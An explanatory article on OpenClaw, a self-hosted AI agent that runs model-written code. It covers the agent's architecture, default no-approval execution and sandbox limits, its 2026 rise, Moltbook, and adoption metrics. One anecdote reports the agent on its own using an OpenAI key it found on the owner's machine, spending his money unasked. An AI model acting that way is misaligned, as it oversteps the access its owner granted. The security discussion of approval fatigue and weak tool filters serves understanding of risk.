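# OpenClaw and personal AI agents that run their own code: why they drew attention in 2025-2026 and what their adoption says about demand

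## What an OpenClaw-style agent is and how it runs code

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a language model do things on a user's computer. The user sends a message in a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and OpenClaw passes it to a model such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Some of the text the model returns is commands, which OpenClaw carries out by opening files, controlling a web browser, sending email, or running a program the model has just written. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025, and within about three months it was one of the most starred projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026.

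A *personal agent* is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks for one person across that person's files, accounts and apps. Some personal agents, including OpenClaw, run code that the model writes for the task at hand. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of such tasks: turning recent conversations into a to-do list, finding a refrigerator for a small apartment on a budget, and benchmarking object-detection methods on the user's own dataset. Developers don't have to build a feature for each task, because the model works out the steps and the program around it provides the tools to carry them out.

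The program surrounding the model is called the *harness*. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file. The harness gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and carries out the actions the model chooses. OpenClaw is a harness, and the model inside it can be replaced. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family among those OpenClaw can use.

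### How it differs from other AI tools

Much of this sounds like what other AI products do, and the categories do overlap. Readers can still tell them apart reasonably well by where the tool runs, what it can access, and when the user can review its work.

A chatbot runs on a company's servers and can access little beyond the conversation and whatever the user uploads. Many chatbots can now also search the web and run code, but they do so on the company's machines. The user reviews the answer before deciding whether to act on it.

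OpenClaw most closely resembles coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which also write and execute code on the developer's own machine. But the developer is usually present while a coding agent works, and the work mostly stays within one project folder. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode for Claude Code in which the user reviews every action, and looser modes that allow more actions without asking. Technically, these agents differ little from OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* acknowledges that Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Goose also enforce approvals in code. The only part of OpenClaw's approach it describes as rarer is doing this in an assistant that takes instructions from many chat channels.

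Browser agents click and type on web pages, often on sites where the user has already logged in. OpenClaw can do the same with its browser tool, but a pure browser agent, unlike OpenClaw, has no command line or general access to the disk. A *hosted agent* runs on a company's servers and reaches the accounts that the user connects to it, so the company can place checks between the agent and those accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* describes how the web version of Claude Code sends its git commands, which record and publish changes to code, through a proxy that verifies the credentials, branch name and destination. The owner of a self-run agent has to set up any such checks.

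| Tool | Where it runs | What it can reach | When the user can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Company's servers | The conversation and uploaded files | Before acting on the answer |
| Coding agent | Developer's machine, usually in a terminal | A project folder and the command line | Before each action in the strictest mode, otherwise when reading the changed code |
| Browser agent | A browser, local or remote | Websites, including logged-in ones | While it clicks, if anyone watches |
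| Hosted agent | Company's servers | Accounts the user has connected | Wherever the company builds in a pause |
| OpenClaw-style agent | A machine the owner controls, often day and night | Files, command line, browser, chat accounts | Before each command if the owner turns prompts on; by default, afterwards |

The last column matters most. A developer using a coding agent is at the keyboard when something looks odd, while an OpenClaw owner may be asleep or on a bus with a phone.

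### From message to reply

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* says that running OpenClaw requires a recent version of Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser), an API key from Anthropic, a phone with WhatsApp, a computer that stays on and some comfort with a terminal. An API key is a secret string that lets a program call the model at the key owner's expense. The guide also warns that "something will break eventually".

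Jin and colleagues divide the running system into five components, and Wang and colleagues divide it into seven. Following a message through the system is an easier way to understand it.

The message arrives through a chat app and goes to the *gateway*, the part of OpenClaw that stays running on the host machine and keeps the chat apps connected. The gateway checks who sent the message, works out which conversation it belongs to, and later sends the answer back through the same app. Other devices, such as a second computer, can connect to the gateway and offer their own capabilities. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, each conversation gets one run at a time, so two tasks cannot scramble its history.

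Next, OpenClaw assembles the prompt. A model keeps nothing between calls, so OpenClaw has to supply all the context again each time. The prompt includes OpenClaw's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the owner's memory files and the available skills. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists further items, including the working folder, the current date and time, and whether the model is working inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts code can reach. The model also receives a list of the tools it may use, which depends partly on the owner's settings. In a read-only session, for example, OpenClaw leaves out its file-editing tools and refuses shell commands.

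A *skill* is a folder containing a file, SKILL.md, with written instructions that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. The folder may also contain scripts and templates. Owners can write their own skills or install other people's from a public registry, ClawHub. Most skills are closer to a memo for a new employee than to a software plug-in, so someone who cannot program can still write one.

OpenClaw then calls the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, such as reading a file, opening a page or running a command. OpenClaw performs the action, trims the result if it is too large, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle is the *agent loop*. Jin and colleagues connect it to an earlier research pattern, ReAct, in which a model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation of what the action did. The observation makes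 the loop useful. If a command fails because a file has moved, the error message goes back to the model, which can look for the file and try again.

The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another tool. OpenClaw then sends the answer to the chat app and saves the session. A run can also end if the owner cancels it or it reaches a time limit. The default limit was 48 hours in one edition of OpenClaw's documentation.

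### Memory and scheduled runs

Two features make OpenClaw feel different from a chatbot with tools, and both are simpler than they look.

The first is persistent memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent stores its memory in plain text files on disk, with "no hidden state". USER.md holds the owner's preferences and current projects, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. OpenClaw loads the two main files at the start of a session and lets the model search the rest. An owner can open and correct these files in any text editor, which few commercial assistants make so easy. Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate arrangement of in-memory caches and vector databases, but the project's own account is the better guide to the default setup.

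When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary. Just before doing so, it runs a silent extra turn that prompts the model to save anything important. A background job that the developers call "dreaming" later reviews the daily notes. It adds an item to MEMORY.md only if the item passes several thresholds, including how often past searches have retrieved it, and it excludes material from untrusted sources.

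A note in the agent's memory, such as "always ask before sending money", goes into the prompt as text. The model will probably follow it, but nothing forces it to. The OpenClaw project tells owners to use approval settings and sandboxing for hard controls, because memory "does not enforce policy".

The second feature is the scheduled run, which lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. Earlier versions had a "heartbeat": OpenClaw started a turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and the model checked for anything that needed attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check" instead. It also runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies another interval, waits until the agent is idle, and sends any news to the owner's direct messages. At the 30-minute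 interval, the model runs 48 times a day without any request from the owner. If there is nothing to report, the model returns a fixed marker and OpenClaw sends no message. Owners can restrict the job to certain hours, edit it, delete it, or add others, such as a calendar summary at seven each morning.

The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* attributes OpenClaw's supposed autonomy to inputs, stored state and a loop. The agent seems to take the initiative because a timer can start the loop, just as a person can. Hermes Agent, a rival, uses the same mechanism. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring prompt that fires "as a normal user turn", so the model receives it as if the user had typed it.

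### One request, followed through

For example, a small business owner might text the agent from a train on December 1, asking it to put November's email invoices into a spreadsheet.

The gateway receives the message and finds the right conversation. The prompt that OpenClaw assembles includes a line from MEMORY.md that names the owner's mail server, and a bookkeeping skill that lists the columns the accountant wants. The model first asks to save a file, `invoices.py`, and then to run the command `python3 invoices.py`. The file might look like this:

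```python
import csv, email, imaplib, os, re
from email.policy import default

box = imaplib.IMAP4_SSL("imap.example.com")
box.login(os.environ["MAIL_USER"], os.environ["MAIL_PASSWORD"])
box.select("INBOX", readonly=True)
_, found = box.search(
    None, '(SINCE 01-Nov-2026 BEFORE 01-Dec-2026 SUBJECT "invoice")')

with open("invoices-november.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    sheet = csv.writer(f)
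    sheet.writerow(["date", "sender", "subject", "amount"])
    for num in found[0].split():
        _, data = box.fetch(num, "(RFC822)")
        msg = email.message_from_bytes(data[0][1], policy=default)
        part = msg.get_body(preferencelist=("plain", "html"))
        text = part.get_content() if part else ""
        hit = re.search(r"Total:?\s*[€$£]?\s*([\d.,]+)", text)
        sheet.writerow([msg["Date"], msg["From"], msg["Subject"],
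                        hit.group(1) if hit else ""])

print("done")
```

It logs in to the mailbox, searches November's mail for subject lines containing "invoice", looks in each message for a number after the word "Total", and writes one row per message to a file that any spreadsheet program can open. It then prints "done", which OpenClaw returns to the model. The model writes a message to the owner saying that the spreadsheet is ready.

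The script has the rights of the operating-system account that runs OpenClaw, so it could read or overwrite any file that account can. It connects to the mail server with the owner's login, which the owner stored on the machine earlier, and the server treats it as a normal login. Only the argument `readonly=True`, which the model chose to include, keeps this script from changing the mailbox. Another script with the same login could delete every message.

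The spreadsheet could also be wrong even if the script runs without errors. If a supplier gives the amount only in an attached PDF, the cell is left empty. The search misses a German supplier's bill with the subject "Rechnung". If "Total 3 items" appears above the price in a message, the script puts a 3 in the amount column. None of these cases produces an error message for the loop to correct, so "done" means only that the script finished. A more careful model would print the number of rows and blanks, or open a few messages first to check their format, but the owner cannot count on that.

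So where could a person have stepped in?

| Moment | What the owner could check | What OpenClaw does by default |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Which tools, folders and passwords the agent has | Runs tools directly on the host, with no sandbox |
| Script saved, not yet run | The text of `invoices.py` | Carries on |
| Command about to start | The command and the folder it will run in | Runs it without asking |
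| Script running | Progress, with the option to cancel | Carries on |
| Output back with the model | The session transcript | Carries on |
| Reply | The message and the finished spreadsheet | Sends it |

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent by default runs commands on the host machine without checking them against a list of approved commands or prompting the owner. The first thing the owner sees is therefore the finished result. An earlier edition of the document stated that "YOLO is the default host behavior", using the slang for "you only live once".

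Owners can tighten this. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* sets out five settings:

- `deny` blocks commands on the host entirely.
- `allowlist` runs approved commands and silently refuses the rest.
- `ask` runs approved commands and puts anything new to a person.
- `auto` sends new commands to an automatic reviewer, which can allow one, refuse it with a reason, or pass it to a person. After three refusals in a row on the gateway machine, a person has to decide.
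- `full` runs everything without ordinary prompts, and is the default.

In `ask` mode, the train passenger would get a request to approve `python3 invoices.py`. OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact command, the working folder and, where it can identify one, the script file. It refuses to run the script if the file changes in the meantime. If nobody can be reached, OpenClaw denies the request by default. But the passenger could tell almost nothing about what the script does from the command alone, and would have to read Python on a phone to judge it.

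Few people will do that many times a day. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals* calls the human-first setting "noisy for busy agents". Anthropic, writing about Claude Code, describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. An owner who turns on every prompt may get a slower assistant and little more protection than an owner who turns on none.

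### Why code reaches further than a list of functions

OpenClaw could have avoided some of this by giving the model only a fixed set of functions, such as `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `add_row`, as many assistants do.

Part of the trouble is speed. Docker's *Code Mode* describes the usual pattern, in which the model calls one tool, waits for the result and then decides what to call next, so a long chain needs one trip to the model per step. With forty invoices, that means one search, forty reads and at least one write, or at least 42 trips. A script does the same work in a single tool call because the loop over the messages runs on the computer. Code can also branch without going back to the model. In a sample from Cloudflare, a model-written script fetches the weather in London and sends an email only if it is sunny.

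The larger gain is that the agent can handle more kinds of tasks. A fixed list of functions covers only the tasks its designers foresaw. If they wrote a function for reading mail but none for totaling by supplier or converting currencies, the agent either can't do the task or has to do the arithmetic without code, which language models don't always do reliably. With a programming language and a command line, the model can write the missing function itself. This is also why the refrigerator comparison and the object-detection benchmark need no work from OpenClaw's developers.

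OpenClaw's experimental *Code mode* lets the model write a small JavaScript or TypeScript program that runs in a confined worker process and calls OpenClaw's ordinary tools. The program can use loops and branches, while OpenClaw still handles each tool call in the usual way. The feature is off unless the owner enables it, according to a later edition of OpenClaw's *Code mode*. OpenClaw's guidance for the feature says that model-generated code "must be treated as hostile".

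The command line's generality also makes it hard to bound the damage from an agent's errors. With a fixed list of functions, an owner can check the worst each one could do. For example, `add_row` can put a wrong row in a spreadsheet but can't empty a mailbox. A tool that runs commands can do anything the account and its passwords permit. OpenClaw's developers warn that tool policy "filters by name, not side effects". An owner who forbids the file-writing tool but leaves the command tool on could easily assume the agent is read-only, even though commands can write files too.

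Lists of approved commands run into a similar problem. Approving `python3` in general approves every Python program that the model might write. OpenClaw lets owners limit an entry to particular arguments, and it has a stricter optional setting that requires review for code typed directly into a command. That setting covers Python, Ruby and PHP, as well as the text-processing tools `awk` and `sed` and the file-search tool `find`, which can also run other commands. A better filter wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it will ever do a given thing, such as delete a file. This is a standard result in computer science. A human or automatic reviewer can therefore catch many bad scripts but can't confirm that every safe script is safe.

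The remaining safeguard is to restrict where the code runs. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes doing this with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, or on two kinds of remote machine. The sandbox is off by default, and version 2.0 did not change that. One setting sandboxes only group chats and other secondary conversations, so code from the owner's main chat still runs on the host.

The invoice script would start in the standard sandbox container, which includes Python, but it would fail when it first tried to reach the mail server, because the container has no network access by default. It would also lack the password, since sandboxed commands do not inherit the host's environment variables. To get the spreadsheet, the owner has to allow the network connection and give the script the password. The container would then still protect the rest of the disk, but it would not stop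 the script from deleting mail. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", useful mainly "when the model does something dumb".

### What stays on the machine and what leaves it

OpenClaw's appeal rests partly on the idea that it runs locally, and much of it does. The gateway, saved conversations, memory files and skills are on the owner's hardware. Commands run there too, unless the owner sends them to a remote machine, but the model usually runs elsewhere.

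Each model call therefore sends an outside company a prompt containing the conversation, the relevant memory files, the skill text and the results of earlier commands. Files stored privately on disk are still sent if they are included in the prompt. The OpenClaw project warns owners to keep secrets out of the notes attached to scheduled jobs, because those notes go into the prompt too. The chat app, such as WhatsApp or Telegram, is another outside party, since the request and the reply travel through its servers.

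Running code can reduce how much of the owner's data reaches the model provider. In the invoice example, the emails travel from the mail server to the owner's computer, and the provider receives only the word "done". If the model had instead called a `read_mail` function forty times, the full text of forty invoices would have gone to the provider. But if the owner asks why three amounts are missing, the model will probably open those three emails to find out, which sends their contents to the provider.

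Memory search is a less obvious way for personal data to leave the owner's machine. To find notes by meaning, OpenClaw converts text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar passages close together. By default, it uses OpenAI's embedding service. An owner who chose Claude as the main model and supplied an OpenAI key for memory search may be sending personal notes to two companies.

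An owner can run OpenClaw entirely on their own computer by using a program such as Ollama or LM Studio, which runs open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download). These can serve as both the main model and the embedding model. The owner also has to make the backup models local, or a failed call may go to an outside provider. A local model will be weaker, because the best downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by some months and the largest of them need far more memory than a home computer has.

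## Why OpenClaw drew attention in early 2026

Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, but most people didn't hear of it until attention surged in late January 2026, about two months later. Much of what made the program unusual was already there in November, so any explanation of the surge has to account for the delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | Steinberger publishes the program as Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay |
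| December 3 | He renames it Clawdis |
| Around January 1, 2026 | He puts his own agent in a public Discord server |
| January 2 | He renames the program Clawdbot |
| January 27 | After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, he renames it Moltbot |
| January 28 | Matt Schlicht opens Moltbook, a forum for AI agents |
| January 30 | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
| February 14 | Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI and that a foundation will take over OpenClaw |
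| March 10 | Meta buys Moltbook |

Some accounts differ by a day. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, puts the first recorded change to the code on November 25.

### From a private relay to a public demonstration

Steinberger had spent 13 years running PSPDFKit, a company whose software displays PDF files inside other apps. After a reported €100 million exit in 2023, he burned out (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). He returned to programming in April 2025, when he found that AI could do the repetitive parts.

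In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he had wanted an AI assistant since that April. He describes loading his WhatsApp messages into a model and asking it what made particular friendships meaningful. The answers moved his friends, but he dropped the idea because he assumed the large AI companies would build such an assistant. By November he was annoyed that it still didn't exist.

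Steinberger built the prototype in an hour. It passed each WhatsApp message to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sent the answer back. He spent a few more hours adding support for images. On a birthday trip to Marrakesh, where the internet was shaky but WhatsApp worked, he used it to translate and to find places to go.

On that trip he sent the agent a voice message without thinking about it. He had built support for text and images only, so he was surprised when a typing indicator appeared and an answer followed. When he asked how it had done this, the agent replied that the message had arrived as a file with no extension, that the file's header indicated Opus audio, and that it had converted the file with ffmpeg, a common media tool. The speech-recognition program Whisper wasn't installed, so the agent had used an OpenAI key it found on the machine to send the recording to OpenAI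 for transcription.

In Steinberger's account, the evidence for these steps is the model's own explanation, and models can misreport what they did. Still, the agent answered a spoken question even though he had given it no way to process speech. It also spent his money by using a key that nobody had told it to use, a less comfortable result of the same freedom.

Steinberger had trouble showing other people what the agent could do, because it was in his WhatsApp and he didn't want to give strangers his phone number. Then a contributor called Shadow sent him code that connected the program to Discord, a chat service where anyone can join a public server. Steinberger hesitated because the program was meant to be a WhatsApp relay, but he accepted the code and put his agent in a public server. The agent had no sandbox, just an instruction to listen only to him. Visitors watched him use it to build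 its own software, and some tried to hack it. He says this is when the idea "clicked for people". He also says the first influencer's videos about the project appeared at the same time, around January 1, and that it gained speed from there.

### Dating the surge

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify AI agents, dates the start of the surge to January 29, when the project was renamed OpenClaw. It reports that the project was soon gaining 17,084 GitHub stars a day, an unprecedented pace for the site. Star counts don't measure users well, but they can help date a surge, and they suggest that this one began before January 29.

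When Steinberger announced that rename, he reported that the project already had more than 100,000 stars and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week. Even at 17,084 stars a day, the three days under the name Moltbot would have added only about 51,000, so roughly half of the 100,000 must have come while the program was still called Clawdbot. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* also reports that Clawdbot was already gaining stars when Anthropic raised the trademark issue, and Steinberger remembers Anthropic's email arriving just when the project "exploded".

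So the surge was under way before January 27. That matters for the explanations on offer, of which there are at least six:

- Models had become able to finish tasks with many steps.
- The agent sat in chat apps that people already used.
- It was open source, ran on the owner's machine and worked with any model.
- It offered access that large companies had withheld.
- Moltbook and the name dispute supplied a spectacle.
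- Prominent endorsements and job offers followed.

All six explanations could be partly true. But a cause that began on January 28 can't have started a surge that was visible on January 26, and a cause that had been in place since November doesn't by itself explain why little happened in December.

### What was already in place

More capable models are a good but partial explanation for the attention OpenClaw drew. Steinberger had once tried to have AI convert part of another project, a terminal tool, into the programming language Rust, and every attempt failed. Four or five months later, he asked OpenAI's Codex to convert it into Zig instead. Codex worked overnight and got all but one detail right. The different target languages make this an imperfect comparison, but the result is consistent with the voice message example. He thinks a model trained to be very good at coding has to become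 good at solving problems in general.

The ability of the underlying models doesn't explain why OpenClaw took off and other programs did not, because anyone could pay to use the same models. It doesn't explain the timing either, since the agent handled the voice message soon after the first prototype, well before the surge. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent, became famous in 2023 with much weaker models, so a surge of attention doesn't require capable ones. Still, a program like OpenClaw would probably have disappointed people a year earlier, when models were less capable.

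OpenClaw also worked through chat apps from the first day. This mattered to users, and Scientific American describes people sending email, managing calendars and checking in to flights from apps they already had open. Fridman thought the step from a terminal to a chat window looked trivial but felt like a "phase shift". Around the new year, the assistant went from one man's WhatsApp to a public Discord server, where it could draw a crowd.

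OpenClaw's openness helped because outsiders could contribute code, including the code for Discord. By mid-February, Willison counted 10,000 recorded changes from 600 contributors. Steinberger says that many of them had never written software before. The agent had access to its own source code and documentation, so a user who disliked something could ask it to change itself. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, says the program's rise challenged the belief that an agent works well only if one provider controls its model, memory, tools and security.

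It is less clear that people came for the open-source license or the privacy of running the agent at home. In late January, Willison found the adoption remarkable given how hard the program was to set up. Steinberger recalls that newcomers on Discord asked him what a terminal was, and that they installed OpenClaw even after he told them not to use it. Such users are unlikely to have strong views on licensing. Steinberger points out that running the agent at home did have one practical advantage, because many websites block traffic from data centers and an agent on a home connection can reach more of them.

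The prototype worked only through Claude Code. *ASTELD* dates support for models from several makers, along with skills and the ClawHub registry, to the end of January, which would be too late for these features to have started the attention. That date is doubtful for at least the registry, because Steinberger describes failing to finish renaming it during the earlier change to Moltbot.

Large companies had already given programmers agents that could act without asking permission, though programmers had to use a terminal and turn off the permission checks. Steinberger says OpenClaw is not much different from Claude Code with those checks off, or Codex in its equivalent mode, and that every engineer he knows runs them that way. The companies had been slower to offer the same access to phone users with no interest in programming.

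Steinberger tried the program on such a person, a friend in Austria who sometimes used ChatGPT. He set everything up and paid for a Claude subscription at about $100 a month. Within days the friend was building small tools and had moved to a $200 plan. A few days later Anthropic blocked him because its rules did not allow that use of a subscription, and he switched to the Chinese company MiniMax for $10 a month. This was one friend, whom Steinberger chose and helped, so the case is weak evidence of how many people would react like that. It does support the narrower point that a large company was restricting something a customer wanted.

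### What could have started it

The public demonstration on Discord and the videos that followed are more likely than these four conditions to have started the surge. They came after the quiet weeks and before the surge, while none of the four conditions changed sharply in late January.

Word of mouth can explain the remaining three weeks or so without any new cause, because growth that keeps doubling looks sudden from outside. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people were following the project on January 1 and the number doubled every four days. There would be 8,000 followers by January 13, which few outsiders would notice, and 64,000 by January 25.

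OpenClaw was also easy to talk about and share. IBM describes demonstrations of agents finishing tasks spreading across X, TikTok and Reddit, helped by memes and a lobster mascot. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that people could get "both very practical and very silly with it". Steinberger said he had beaten so many funded startups because they all took themselves too seriously. He had given his agent a personality because Claude Code did not write the way a friend does on WhatsApp. He had also set a timer to prompt it every half hour, at first with little more than an instruction to surprise him. The model seldom did much with this, but when he was in the hospital for a shoulder operation, it messaged him to ask if he was okay.

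This account rests largely on Steinberger's memory. He was busy, short of sleep and at the center of events, and he may give his own demonstration too much weight. An enthusiastic user with a large following, such as Federico Viticci, could have mattered more. Viticci, who edits the Apple news site MacStories, called running the agent on his Mac mini the most fun and productive experience he'd had with AI in a while.

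### The name dispute

The program's popularity led Anthropic to object to a name that sounded like Claude, so the dispute could not have caused the initial surge.

Steinberger had been trying out names for weeks. An earlier one, Clawdis, combined a claw with the TARDIS, the time machine in the television series *Doctor Who*, and the first mascot was a lobster inside one. He switched to Clawdbot after finding a short web address he liked. An Anthropic employee then sent him a friendly email complaining about the name, and he asked for two days. When a second email said the lawyers were getting uneasy, he chose Moltbot because he had the web addresses for it, though he didn't much like the name.

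Cryptocurrency promoters had been watching Steinberger's accounts before the name change, and when he gave up the old name on X, they took it within about five seconds. He then renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake, and they took that name within half a minute. They used the captured accounts to advertise tokens and distribute malware. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) reports that a fake coin called $CLAWD reached a value of $16 million before Steinberger called it a scam and the price collapsed. He told Fridman that he had been close to tears and to deleting the project.

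The project's main developer prepared the next name change in secret. He used decoy names, paid $10,000 for an X business account and called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether "OpenClaw" would be a problem. Within a week, reporters had three names, a conflict with a large company and a crime to write about, which probably widened the audience. The developer also lost several days of work when the most people were arriving.

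### Moltbook

Moltbook brought OpenClaw more public attention than the name dispute did, and it is harder to judge. Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened it as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents could post. He said his own OpenClaw agent built the entire site, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Owners gave their agents a skill with instructions for using the site, and OpenClaw's timer then prompted the agents to visit every few hours to read and perhaps post.

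Within days, posts appeared about machine consciousness, a lobster religion called Crustafarianism and the end of humanity. Elon Musk described this as the early stages of the "singularity", the point at which AI would improve beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" but soon changed his mind and called it a dumpster fire.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of about 88 each. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register, so a short script could have created a million. It also didn't check that a poster was an AI, and a person could publish as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database with a key visible in the site's own code,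 and its researchers confirmed this by editing an existing post. They concluded that the site consisted largely of people running fleets of bots, as Fortune (2026) reported on February 2.

That doesn't show how much of the content people steered. An owner can tell an agent what to write, and the resulting post looks the same as one the agent produced on its timer. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person sends instructions at irregular times. For each account, Li calculated the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Perfectly even gaps score 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous, scores above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything between as unclear.

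The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 of them had posted the five times the method requires. The method classified 15.3 percent of those as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as unclear.

These shares are less precise than they look. An agent that wakes on a strict schedule but posts on a random half of its visits scores about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group even though no human is involved. A long outage has a larger effect, and Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap scores about 1.5, so a perfectly regular agent could count as human-influenced unless the calculation excludes the outage.

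Li uses the outage to test the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, so the agents of attentive owners should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This supports the method, though the outage itself may have made some of those accounts look irregular. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's account profile, showed no relation to timing. Li takes this to mean that they measure different things, but it could also mean that one of the measures is poor.

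Li's finding about the famous posts is firmer because it doesn't depend on the exact shares. Of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one was prompted by the site's own design, and one was mixed. Four closely coordinated accounts also wrote 32 percent of all comments. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

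Steinberger called Moltbook "the finest slop" and pointed out that nobody could tell how much of it came from owners asking their agents to joke about the end of the world. People still wrote to him in capital letters, begging him to shut it down. Even the posts that no one steered can be explained without supposing that the agents had awakened. Binns notes that models learn from forums and blogs, so they write like forum users when they post on a forum.

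Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents had become independent. It is somewhat better evidence of interest, because thousands of people set up an agent and connected it within days. Moltbook appeared too late to have started OpenClaw's rise, but it could have helped drive a second wave. *ASTELD* counts more than 60,000 new stars in the four days after January 29, when Moltbook was in the news. OpenClaw's new name and wider press coverage came in the same days, so the stars alone can't show how much Moltbook contributed.

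The forum stayed busy after the early excitement, but with far fewer authors. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset of its posts, classes 64.1 percent of them as related to cryptocurrency. Meta bought the site on March 10 for an undisclosed sum and brought Schlicht's team into its AI division. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) later counted 202,213 posts in fifteen days of April and May, not far below the 226,938 in the fourteen days Li studied. But only 3,479 authors wrote them, and the busiest tenth of those authors wrote 78 percent. One account posted every 3.4 minutes on average throughout the period. The two studies may count authors differently, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it.

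### The move to OpenAI

By early February, investors and large AI companies were contacting Steinberger. He considered carrying on alone, but the project was costing him between $10,000 and $20,000 a month, partly because he passed its sponsorship money to the developers of software it relied on. He could have raised money for a company, but he had already run one for 13 years and expected a conflict of interest. If a volunteer sent him a feature that businesses would pay for, such as an audit log, he would be tempted to keep it out of the free version.

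That left the large companies, of which Steinberger favored Meta and OpenAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spent a week trying the program and sent him praise and complaints. Before their first call, Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish some coding, and they then argued about whether Claude Code or Codex was better. OpenAI offered computing speed that Steinberger could only hint at. He told both companies that OpenClaw had to stay open source, perhaps on the model of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google builds Chrome on.

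On February 14, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. He wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he said required more work on safety and access to the newest models and research. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported the hire the next day. In a statement reproduced in *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (Tsai, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would keep supporting the project and predicted that personal agents would "quickly become core to our product offerings".

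Roytburg reports that after OpenAI hired Steinberger, critics asked whether a project built as an alternative to the big AI companies had sold out to one of them. Readers of Tsai's blog called it a publicity hire and doubted that OpenAI had gained anything a competitor couldn't copy in a week. One suspected that OpenAI had staged the whole craze, but offered no evidence beyond the order of events. The more ordinary explanation is that the project's popularity led to the job offer. The suspicion isn't absurd, though, because Steinberger had been praising Codex in public since at least October 2025 and OpenAI was helping with his model costs.

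By then OpenClaw was famous enough for another company to use its name in marketing. AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a vague Super Bowl commercial and presented its product as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a username. The commercial and the hire came at least a week after the second rename, too late to have started the surge, but they could have helped keep the program in the news until March, when the installation craze took hold in China.

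## What stars, downloads, tokens and user counts show

By March 2026, OpenClaw had more stars on GitHub than any other software project. Supporters cited the star count, and later record downloads, as evidence that people wanted personal agents. Critics cited falling interest. These figures measure different things, but most arguments about OpenClaw's popularity use them interchangeably.

*Attention* means that people have heard of a product and looked at it. A *first trial* means that someone has installed it and asked it to do something. *Regular use* is harder to define, but for a personal agent it might mean giving it tasks most weeks. *Retention* is the share of people who try a product and are still using it after a stated time. It differs from regular use because a product with 10,000 active users every week could have the same 10,000 all year or a new 10,000 each week. *Willingness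 to pay* is how much people will spend on a product when nobody else is paying for it. Demand, in the sense that matters for the future of personal agents, depends mostly on retention and willingness to pay, which are the hardest of these for outsiders to observe.

| Measure | Event it records | What raises it without more users | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Someone with a GitHub account clicks a button | News coverage, fake accounts | Attention |
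| Bug reports and code changes | An account submits one | AI-written submissions | Trial, some regular use |
| npm downloads | A computer fetches the package | Updates, automated builds | Trial, loosely regular use |
| OpenRouter tokens | A model reads or writes text for a participating app | Longer tasks, timers, free models | Regular use, and payment if the model costs money |
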